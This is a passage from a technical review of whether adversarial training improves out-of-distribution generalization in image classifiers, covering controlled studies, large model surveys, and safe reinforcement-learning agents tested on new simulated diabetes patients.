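| Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | Euclidean length | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | Sum of the weights | 0.90 | 1.04 |

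An $\ell_\infty$ opponent can change every feature by the full amount, so using a second feature doesn't dilute the attack, and (0.5, 0) is the best choice in this example. If we record the spurious feature in units that make its values three times as large, a weight of 0.083 has the same effect as 0.25 did before, and a change of 1 is only a third as large relative to the feature's values. The attacked loss of the model that uses both features falls from 1.04 to 0.74, so training favors using the spurious feature again. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with five features, where $\ell_\infty$ training increased spurious reliance only if the spurious features had the larger scale.

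The paper acknowledges the theorem's two main limitations. The theorem concerns the expected loss, not what a model learns from a finite sample. It also assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which is true of an object and its background but not of an object and its colour.

### Twenty image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, a common type of image network. The networks came in two sizes, each trained on the ImageNet photo collection with $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks at five strengths. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, from 75.8% to 56.1% for the larger network at the strongest $\ell_2$ setting, so they measured accuracy on shifted images as a fraction of accuracy on ImageNet.

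This fraction was lower for the adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unfamiliar backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to ImageNet photographs, the fraction was about the same for all networks. The linear model predicts this difference between the datasets, because a blurred object still stands in front of its usual background. But ObjectNet also changes rotations and viewpoints, so we can't conclude from it that the backgrounds alone lowered the fraction.

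ImageNet-9 tests how much a network relies on backgrounds. It pastes each object onto a background from either another image of the same class or an image of a random class, and measures the difference in accuracy. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks had a larger gap than under ordinary training, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks did. With the strongest $\ell_2$ training, the larger network lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. On Waterbirds, which places most land birds on land and most water birds on water, the corresponding gap grew for all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the $\ell_\infty$ networks.

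The remaining two benchmarks measure how much accuracy falls when noise covers the object and when it covers the surroundings. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand classes, only $\ell_2$ training did. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with so many classes, a smaller change is enough to make a background indicate a wrong class, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack can disrupt it. That would fit the role of scale in their theory, but they did not measure the scales. In some larger networks, $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to make networks rely less on backgrounds than ordinary training did, which the theory does not explain.

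They also ran the experiment in reverse. They tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint correlated with the class, then trained networks on them with standard training. Networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same correlation. Selecting networks by robust accuracy alone would therefore favor the one trained where tint was most predictive, which is a poor choice if tints change after deployment.

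### When perturbations reduce spurious reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions under which perturbations help. Their data have two classes and two features. Each feature has two clusters, one per class, and its separability is high if the clusters are far apart relative to their spread. The core feature always falls in the cluster that matches the label, while the spurious feature does so in a fraction $\zeta$ of examples. The training data have a high $\zeta$. The test data are unperturbed and have $\zeta=0.5$, so the spurious feature doesn't help predict their labels.

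Adversarial training is hard to analyze exactly because the attack changes with the model, so Wang, Pan and Wang study a two-stage proxy. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, shift every training point once in the direction that most hurts this classifier, and fit a second classifier to the shifted points. They then compare the two classifiers on the test data.

When the correlation was severe and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, the second classifier did worse under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. But $\ell_\infty$ perturbations helped when the correlation was moderate, over a broad range of separabilities, and when it was severe but the core feature was easier to separate. The $\ell_2$ perturbations brought no consistent gain.

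A simpler classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it weights each feature by the feature's average value in the direction of the label. This average is $\mu_1$ for the core feature and $\mu_2(2\zeta-1)$ for the spurious feature, whose clusters lie at a distance $\mu_2$ from the midpoint. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation subtracts the same $\epsilon$ from both averages, so it removes a larger fraction of the smaller one. With $\epsilon=0.1$, this gives the following weights.

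| $\zeta$ | Core distance $\mu_1$ | Spurious distance $\mu_2$ | Spurious weight ÷ core weight, clean data | Same ratio, perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The perturbation reduces spurious reliance in the first and last rows and increases it in the middle row, as in the paper. An $\ell_2$ perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it would leave this ratio unchanged.

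The proxy leaves out the repeated contest between model and attack. In the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, spurious features become useful because the attack concentrates on whatever features the model currently uses. In the proxy, the second classifier is never attacked on its own weights. Wang, Pan and Wang ran standard adversarial training on their synthetic data and found similar patterns, but their proofs do not cover it. Their theoretical plots also use a budget of only 0.01, with cluster centres between 0.5 and 3 from the midpoint. The experiments used only synthetic data and linear classifiers, because separability is hard to measure in real images. The work therefore shows that harm from correlation shift isn't inevitable, but it gives engineers no practical way to predict whether $\ell_\infty$ training will help.

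### A guarantee for small shifts

The theory is more favourable when the shift is small. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, consider test distributions that one can produce by moving each training input by at most $r$, with labels depending on inputs in the same way as before. Suppose that changes of size up to $2r$ to the training inputs alter the model's loss by at most $\epsilon$ on average. With probability at least $1-\theta$, the worst loss over these distributions then differs from the training loss by at most

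$$\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\ln 2+2\ln(1/\theta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an input, $D$ the largest total difference between two inputs, $M$ the largest possible loss and $n$ the number of training examples. They also prove that adversarial training can reach a small $\epsilon$, under conditions that include a well-behaved loss surface.

For real images, the second term is far too large to be useful. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image runs from 0 to 1, $D$ can be as large as 3,072. With $r=8/255$, the exponent is about six million, so no dataset could be large enough. The theorem still explains why robustness should help with small shifts, because the model already withstands slight changes to each input. Yi and colleagues exclude large shifts, such as the one from photographs to cartoons, which changes most pixels.

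Their experiments with corrupted CIFAR-10 images mostly agree with this. At the highest severity, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training raised average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption from 57.8% to 73.8%. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 80.2% with Gaussian noise, but fell from 67.0% to 41.0% with fog and from 36.8% to 16.1% when the contrast changed. So even among corruptions that leave the object and its background in place, the effect depends on whether the corruption resembles the attack.

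Yi and colleagues report a much larger benefit on ImageNet-C than one would expect from the steady ratios that Moayeri and colleagues found. Adversarial training with $\ell_2$ attacks raised average accuracy from 15.0% to 36.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because changes in brightness alone reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 74.0% to 33.7%, while the adversarially trained network still reached 62.2%.

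They also tested language models, adding the perturbations to the vectors that represent words. A model trained to classify long film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative scored 88.5% on a set of short film reviews with adversarial training and 87.0% without it. The two sets differ in source and style, and no one knows whether this shift is as small as the theorem requires.

### Bird recordings

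*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) studies a larger natural shift. Heinrich and colleagues trained networks on recordings that each focus on a single bird, and tested them on continuous recordings from fixed microphones in the field, which contain wind, other background noise and overlapping calls. They describe this change as covariate shift. Each network trained only on species from its test set, so unfamiliar species did not affect the result.

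They measured performance by average precision per species, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over seven field datasets, adversarial training raised the mean from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, came on a dataset from Peru with much background noise and many overlapping calls. Datasets further from the training data tended to show larger gains. The evidence for this trend is weak, because there were only seven datasets and the rank correlation was only 0.43 for the better of the two attack methods.

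The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attacking inputs, because the method also perturbs the network's weights during training and ordinary training doesn't. Perturbing the weights is meant to find solutions that are less sensitive to small weight changes. Heinrich and colleagues also chose the attack strength using field recordings from an eighth site, so they tuned the method on the kind of shift they later tested it on.

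The networks also did not become very robust. Adversarial training used perturbations of size 0.1, but attacks half that size on the classification output destroyed more than 99% of every network's performance. The adversarially trained networks still did better in the field, so the training may have helped as data augmentation or regularization rather than by making them robust. In that case, a method designed for one problem would have helped with another, but this would not show that robustness and field performance improve together.

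### Robustness in an unseen domain

A network's robustness could also carry over to a new domain even if its accuracy on unaltered images suffers. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, measured both. They trained networks on several domains, with or without PGD attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range, and tested them on a domain left out of training. Among their datasets, PACS and OfficeHome contain drawings as well as photographs, VLCS combines four photo collections, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. Accuracy under attack in the table was measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

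| Dataset | Unaltered images, unseen domain, ordinary training | Unaltered images, unseen domain, adversarial training | Under attack, training domains, adversarial training | Under attack, unseen domain, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 58.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 74.6% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
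| Camelyon17 | 93.6% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

The normally trained networks had almost no accuracy under attack in any domain. After adversarial training, most of the robustness carried over to the unseen domain, except on TerraIncognita, where almost none did. On the first four datasets, TRADES gave more robustness than PGD training in both the training domains and the unseen one. Improving robustness to attacks in known domains therefore often improves it in new ones.

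Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images in the unseen domain on every dataset. Some of this drop is the usual effect of adversarial training, which also lowered accuracy in the training domains. But on the first four datasets, accuracy fell more in the unseen domain. On PACS, for example, it fell by 1.9 points in the training domains and by 4.9 points in the unseen one. So adversarial training made these networks less accurate overall and slightly worse at generalizing.

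On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, the loss was about 2 points in both the training hospitals and the unseen one. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that differences between hospitals may resemble pixel perturbations. (Their ordinary network scored far above the 73.3% in the earlier experiment on model-based domain generalization, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.)

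They also examined certified robustness, a proven guarantee that no change below a given size alters the prediction. On PACS, the average guaranteed size was only about 6% smaller in unseen domains, but the drop for the unseen hospital was four times as large. Visual similarity did not predict how well robustness transferred. Of the four PACS domains, photographs looked least like the others, yet the guarantees for image scaling and shifting transferred best to them.

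### One perturbation for a whole domain

Xin and colleagues brought the attack closer to a change of domain by making the opponent apply the same perturbation to all images in a domain, instead of a separate one to each. For small perturbations, standard adversarial training roughly adds the penalty

$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert\big],$$

where $\nabla_x\ell$ is the direction in which a change to the input raises the loss fastest. With a shared perturbation, the penalty for each domain becomes

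$$\epsilon\,\big\lVert\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x\ell]\big\rVert.$$

If two images have opposite gradients of length 1, the standard penalty is $\epsilon$, but the shared penalty is zero because the gradients cancel. The shared penalty therefore mainly discourages a model from relying on features that the images in a domain have in common, such as a grassy background, and has little effect on its use of individual objects' shapes. Xin and colleagues also show that the usual penalty in invariant risk minimization is the square of a reweighted version of the shared penalty.

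They compared the two forms on two datasets with mainly correlation shift (ColoredMNIST and NICO, which has objects in different contexts) and two with mainly diversity shift.

| Training | ColoredMNIST | NICO | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| One perturbation per example | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| One perturbation per domain | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

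Standard adversarial training did not help under correlation shift and made little difference under diversity shift. Its small gain on PACS contrasts with the loss that Alhamoud and colleagues found, but the two groups used different networks and attack settings. Sharing the perturbation gave a large gain on ColoredMNIST, but on the two natural-image datasets, NICO and TerraIncognita, the gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

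In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) also found that perturbing each image separately helped little, raising average accuracy on four datasets from 71.1% to 71.2%. On NICO, making these perturbations larger severely reduced accuracy, while perturbations of the same size shared across images did not. They argue that real shifts are usually much larger than the changes in standard adversarial training, so training should allow large changes that leave the objects recognizable.

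A shared perturbation also helps most with several training domains. When Xin and colleagues trained on a single ColoredMNIST domain, the gain over ordinary training fell from 9.9 points to 0.2. The large gain so depended on knowing which domain each image came from, information that standard adversarial training does not use.

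## Surveys of many image classifiers

The controlled studies above changed the training method and tried to hold the rest of the setup fixed. A survey collects existing models and runs them all on the same tests. It can cover far more architectures and training sets than a controlled study can, but nobody assigned the training methods at random. A model that resists attacks may also be larger or newer, or may have seen more images, and any of these could explain its score on shifted data. The surveys below compare adversarial robustness with OOD generalization, and none of them measures constraint satisfaction.

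The main confounder is ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on new images from the training distribution. A model that recognizes more dogs in ordinary photographs usually recognizes more dogs in unusual ones too. If a new training method raises accuracy on shifted images by three points, the model may just be better in general. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, which can instead hide a real gain in robustness.

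### Effective robustness

To separate the two effects, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, first worked out how well a standard model should do. They took 78 ImageNet models trained without any special method for robustness and plotted each model's ordinary accuracy, $\text{acc}_1$, against its accuracy on shifted images, $\text{acc}_2$. A curve $\beta$ fitted to these points gives the shifted accuracy to expect at any level of ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

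$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Suppose standard models with 80% accuracy on ordinary images typically score 68% on the shifted images, and those with 90% typically score 79%. A model that scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones then has an effective robustness of 7 points, and one that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −3 points. The second model is still right more often on the shifted images, so someone who only cares about those images should choose it.

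A training method can have positive effective robustness even if it makes a network less accurate on both standard and shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which is the network's accuracy on shifted images with the special training minus its accuracy on them without it. In this case, relative robustness is negative.

### From synthetic to natural shifts

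Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic shifts, which alter existing images by a known procedure, such as adding noise or running an adversarial attack. Others were natural shifts, which use unmodified images from a different source. One of these was ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating the procedure used to create the original ImageNet test set.

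Robustness to synthetic shifts transferred little to natural shifts. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to adversarial attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For corruptions such as noise and blur, the correlation was 0.24. Some individual corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts better than these averages did, but networks trained on blurred or brightened images still gained no substantial effective robustness on the natural datasets.

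Two video tests were an exception. Each tests a model on a video frame and the frames just before and after it, and counts the model as right only if it is right on all of them. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test and 4.9 on the other. These are the natural tests most like an attack, since the score depends on the worst of several nearly identical images, and the result fits the theory that adversarial training helps with small shifts. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points. They lost less accuracy between the central frame and the worst one than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but were still wrong on the worst frame more often than the standard ResNet-50.

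In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the more general claim that gains on synthetic tests do not carry over. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and compared error rates on it with those on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Model | Error, photographs | Error, renditions | Gap |
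|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, ten times as much labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 (a larger network) | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

AugMix trains on random combinations of simple image edits. DeepAugment passes training images through another network while randomly disturbing that network's internal workings, which distorts the images in more varied ways. Together they cut the error on renditions by more than ten points with almost no increase in error on photographs, so artificial changes to training images can help with a natural shift. Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table but the highest error in both columns. The gap narrowed only because error rose more on photographs than on renditions.

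A different adversarially trained network, with an architecture designed to remove noise, did better in Taori and colleagues' analysis of the same dataset. It had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. So adversarial training can help with renditions, depending on the network.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that classifiers that were more robust to synthetic blur tended to be more robust to real blurry photographs. But no method helped on every shift. They trained classifiers on storefronts from the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on storefronts in France, where error rates roughly doubled regardless of the kind of data augmentation they used. French storefronts differ in design and architecture, while the augmentations mostly change texture and fine detail. The two groups therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. Synthetic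 training helps with some natural shifts, but an average over many synthetic tests is a poor predictor of which ones.

### Why attacks do not follow the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, a wider study of more than 3,000 models, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that a model's accuracy on shifted data often follows its accuracy on ordinary test data almost exactly. Plotted on suitably rescaled axes, the models fall close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 for a re-created CIFAR-10 test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

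Their explanation uses two classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. In a simplified version, the shift moves the centres to $\pm(\mu+s\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1 and $s$ is a distance. A linear classifier whose weights $\theta$ have length 1 then has the accuracies

$$\text{acc}_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \text{acc}_2=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu+s\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

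where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\Delta$ is random, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which is close to zero in high dimensions. Shifted accuracy then depends on the classifier only through its ordinary accuracy. (The full version also rescales $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which gives the line a slope other than one.)

Suppose instead that an opponent who has seen the classifiers chooses $\Delta$. There are 10,000 dimensions, $s=3\sigma$, and two classifiers that each rely on a different feature. Both have $\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma=2$, so both are 97.7% accurate. A random shift changes this value by about 0.03, which barely affects accuracy. An opponent who pushes directly against the first classifier's feature lowers its value to −1 and its accuracy to 15.9%. The second classifier stays at 97.7%, so ordinary accuracy no longer predicts shifted accuracy.

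When an opponent can perturb each input separately by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$, every linear classifier in this example loses the same amount of margin, and the points still form a line. If the limit applies to each feature separately instead, a classifier that uses one feature loses $\epsilon$ and one that spreads its weight equally over all 10,000 loses $100\epsilon$. The line disappears when equally accurate models differ in how vulnerable they are to the perturbation. Training makes neural networks differ enormously in this respect, as the earlier CIFAR-10 results showed.

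Miller and colleagues also found natural shifts where accuracy before and after the shift did not follow a line. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. This variation may help explain why ordinary training gave such different results on this dataset in two experiments described earlier. On CIFAR-10, random noise gave a weak linear fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44, but this rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real images.

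Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. Shifted accuracy rose in a line with ordinary accuracy on only some pairs. On others, networks with nearly the same ordinary accuracy had very different shifted accuracy, or every network failed on the shifted data, or the two accuracies had no clear relation. Higher ordinary accuracy never systematically went with lower shifted accuracy, though, and it was the best single predictor of shifted accuracy that they measured on the training distribution.

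Wenzel and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that account for the correlations among many measurements. One factor covered ordinary error, error under attack and error on artificially corrupted images. A separate factor appeared only in the measurements on naturally shifted data. Once they adjusted for ordinary accuracy, error under attack added almost no information about accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on another shifted dataset predicted it much better.

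This is limited evidence against a single underlying robustness. The networks differed in architecture, fine-tuning and data augmentation, but adversarial training was not among the fine-tuning methods. The result is a reason for engineers not to choose among ordinary networks by how well they resist attacks, but it doesn't show what adversarial training would do to any of them.

### Whether robustness itself generalizes

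A network that resists attacks on its training distribution might lose that resistance on new data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *OODRobustBench* with 706 models that already had some adversarial robustness. They attacked the models on 23 shifted datasets, and separately used six unforeseen kinds of attack on ordinary images. The table gives the average loss of robust accuracy, in percentage points, and the ceiling they predicted for future models.

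| Training | Loss on shifted data | Loss under unforeseen attacks | Ceiling on shifted data | Ceiling under unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ attacks | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

For most dataset shifts, robustness (accuracy under attack) on shifted data was close to a linear function of robustness on ordinary data, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. This is compatible with the failure of Miller and colleagues' line, because that line relates accuracy without an attack to accuracy on other data. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 between ordinary accuracy and robustness on shifted data.

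Two models in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ranking illustrate the trend. One has a robust accuracy of 43.3% on ordinary images and 25.3% on shifted ones, and the other has 70.7% and 44.4%. A gain of ten points on ordinary images thus corresponds to a gain of about seven on shifted ones. Extending the line to a model with perfect robustness on ordinary images gives 65% on shifted ones, close to the ceiling of 66% that they calculated from all their models. For ImageNet photographs with added fog, the gain is much smaller, at about one point for every ten.

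The ceilings are less reliable than the slopes. No model in that ranking is above 71% on ordinary images, so the ceilings come from extending the line far beyond the data. They also depend on fitting a straight line to unscaled percentages. For a model with 90% robustness on ordinary images, that line predicts 58% on shifted ones. A line through the same two models on the rescaled axes that Miller and colleagues use predicts 66%, and has no ceiling below 100%. The trend still gives a reason to expect that better versions of current methods will keep losing a good deal of robustness on new data.

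A model's robustness also varies with the type of attack. Models that resisted pixel changes of one size generally resisted larger ones and, to a lesser extent, changes measured with a different norm. But on CIFAR-10, robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes had almost no correlation with robustness to an attack that moves pixels around instead of recolouring them. One training method ranked 70th for ordinary robustness but third when Li and colleagues counted shifted data and unforeseen attacks.

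They also tested methods designed for shifted data. CARD-Deck was the top entry on a public leaderboard for corrupted images.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, shifted | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Several attacks as domains | 78.0% | 59.9% | 43.3% | 26.2% |

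CARD-Deck is far ahead on shifted images but has practically no robustness, which clearly separates the two properties. The method in the last row combines adversarial training with risk extrapolation and treats each type of attack as a domain, an approach the first section gave as an example of shared notation. It did worse than plain adversarial training in every column. Li and colleagues still think a better combination might work, perhaps one that treats groups of data as the domains.

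### Larger and more recent models

The early surveys mostly covered ImageNet classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) covered 326 models, including vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. Across all the models, adversarial robustness and OOD robustness had no statistically significant correlation.

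Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of models that were alike except for one feature, which makes this part of the survey closer to an experiment. The table lists accuracy under attack and accuracy on shifted images, both as fractions of ordinary accuracy. The shifted images include renditions, sketches and silhouettes.

| Change to the models | Models per group | Under attack, before → after | Shifted images, before → after |
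|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 14 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Larger training set, transformers | 16 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Pretraining without labels, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Training on images and text | 24 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
| Modern 600-epoch training recipe | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

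The two measures rise together in two rows and move in opposite directions in three. The evidence that transformers and vision-language models do worse under attack is weak, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.2. The evidence for the last row is stronger. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the long recipe moves decision boundaries away from the training examples, which helps against small changes, but that it also fits the network too closely to the training distribution.

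The paper concludes that adversarial training improves OOD robustness, but the rise from 0.60 to 0.63 is not statistically significant. These scores are fractions of ordinary accuracy, which fell from 82% to 74%. Multiplying the averages gives an accuracy on shifted data of roughly 49% without adversarial training and 47% with it. As in the video tests, the relative loss was smaller, but the classifiers gave slightly fewer correct answers.

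The older finding holds more strongly for vision-language models. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of these models, including six adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images and text. The tests used objects with misleading labels stuck to them, unaltered photographs that earlier networks had misclassified, and generated pictures of animals in odd scenes. The adversarially fine-tuned versions did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. SigLIP2, a newer model without such training, did best overall.

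Jia and colleagues describe the two kinds of CLIP as comparable on ordinary ImageNet images, but they don't calculate effective robustness. This matters for their test on misclassified photographs, which come from ImageNet-A, a dataset built from the mistakes of a ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A small difference in ImageNet accuracy could therefore look like a large difference in robustness.

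Adversarial training also still lowers ordinary accuracy. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a main obstacle to using the method, along with poor transfer of robustness between attacks that obey different norms. Pretraining can reduce these problems but doesn't remove them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways to fine-tune a pretrained network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and tests each on other attacks and on common corruptions. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, but adversarial pretraining did best when the fine-tuning budget was small. The study doesn't test natural shifts, though it cites later work in which robustness to corruptions better predicts robustness to natural shifts if the corruptions are varied enough.

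### Training on more diverse data

In 2020 more diverse training data was the only intervention that Taori and colleagues found to help on several natural shifts, and the benefit was small. The best case reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. That part of their conclusion is out of date for some shifts. The vision-language models in Hesse and colleagues' comparison were, on average, as accurate on renditions and sketches as on ordinary photographs. (The shifted sets contain different images and sometimes fewer classes, so a ratio of 1.00 does not prove that the shift is harmless.)

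Quantity alone does not explain the benefit. When Taori and colleagues trained on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. A network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on that test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Its "attacks" include corruptions, masks and style changes that were not optimized against the model, so most of them are closer to distribution shifts. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point fall in the share of correct answers that became wrong after these changes. That is about 13 points over the whole range, partly because the models trained on more data were also larger. DINOv2, trained on a carefully selected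 collection, did slightly better than SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images.

The content of the training data seems to matter more. Hendrycks and colleagues had already noted that pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures helped with renditions, and that Instagram, unlike ImageNet, is full of renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tests this explanation for CLIP. Earlier work had removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. The new study trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, then removed all the renditions and kept 57 million photographs. CLIP trained only on these did much worse on renditions. Its earlier success came largely from training on renditions, so the test was not out of distribution in the usual sense. This may not be the full explanation, since Hesse and colleagues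 found that vision-language models outperform other models with similarly large training sets.

The vision-language models in Hesse and colleagues' comparison were trained on diverse data but were, if anything, easier to attack than their counterparts. This is evidence against the idea that robustness and OOD generalization fail for a single reason that diverse data removes. In Li and colleagues' survey, extra data raised robustness on both ordinary and shifted images, but those networks were also trained against attacks. Pretraining without labels improved both robustness and OOD generalization, which is the best evidence here for some shared cause, although it improved robustness much less than adversarial training did.

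A simpler account fits most of these results. Networks learn to ignore a change by training on many examples of it, and the benefit extends to similar changes. A large collection of web images includes cartoons, sketches and bad lighting, so training on it helps a network handle those. Adversarial training supplies perturbations computed against the network, which the web collection lacks.

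## Experiments on whether agents trained under constraints keep them in new conditions

Image classifiers do not act, so the surveys above could not test whether a model that stays within a limit in training still does so elsewhere. Engineers can test this with reinforcement-learning agents by training an agent in a constrained Markov decision process and then changing either the environment or what the agent observes. The duality gap described earlier makes it harder to find a good policy, whereas most of the policies below already meet their limits in training.

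### Trained on one patient, tested on nine

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports such a test on simulated people with diabetes. Every five minutes, an agent can recommend a dose of insulin or a meal. Too much insulin makes blood glucose fall too low, and too little lets it rise too high. The simulator contains ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. The patients differ in ways the agent cannot observe, such as how strongly their glucose responds to insulin.

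For each combination of age group and diabetes type, they trained eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms on one patient. They then tested the policies on nine other patients for seven simulated days. The table gives the time in range (the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL) and a clinical risk index (lower is better).

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
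|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

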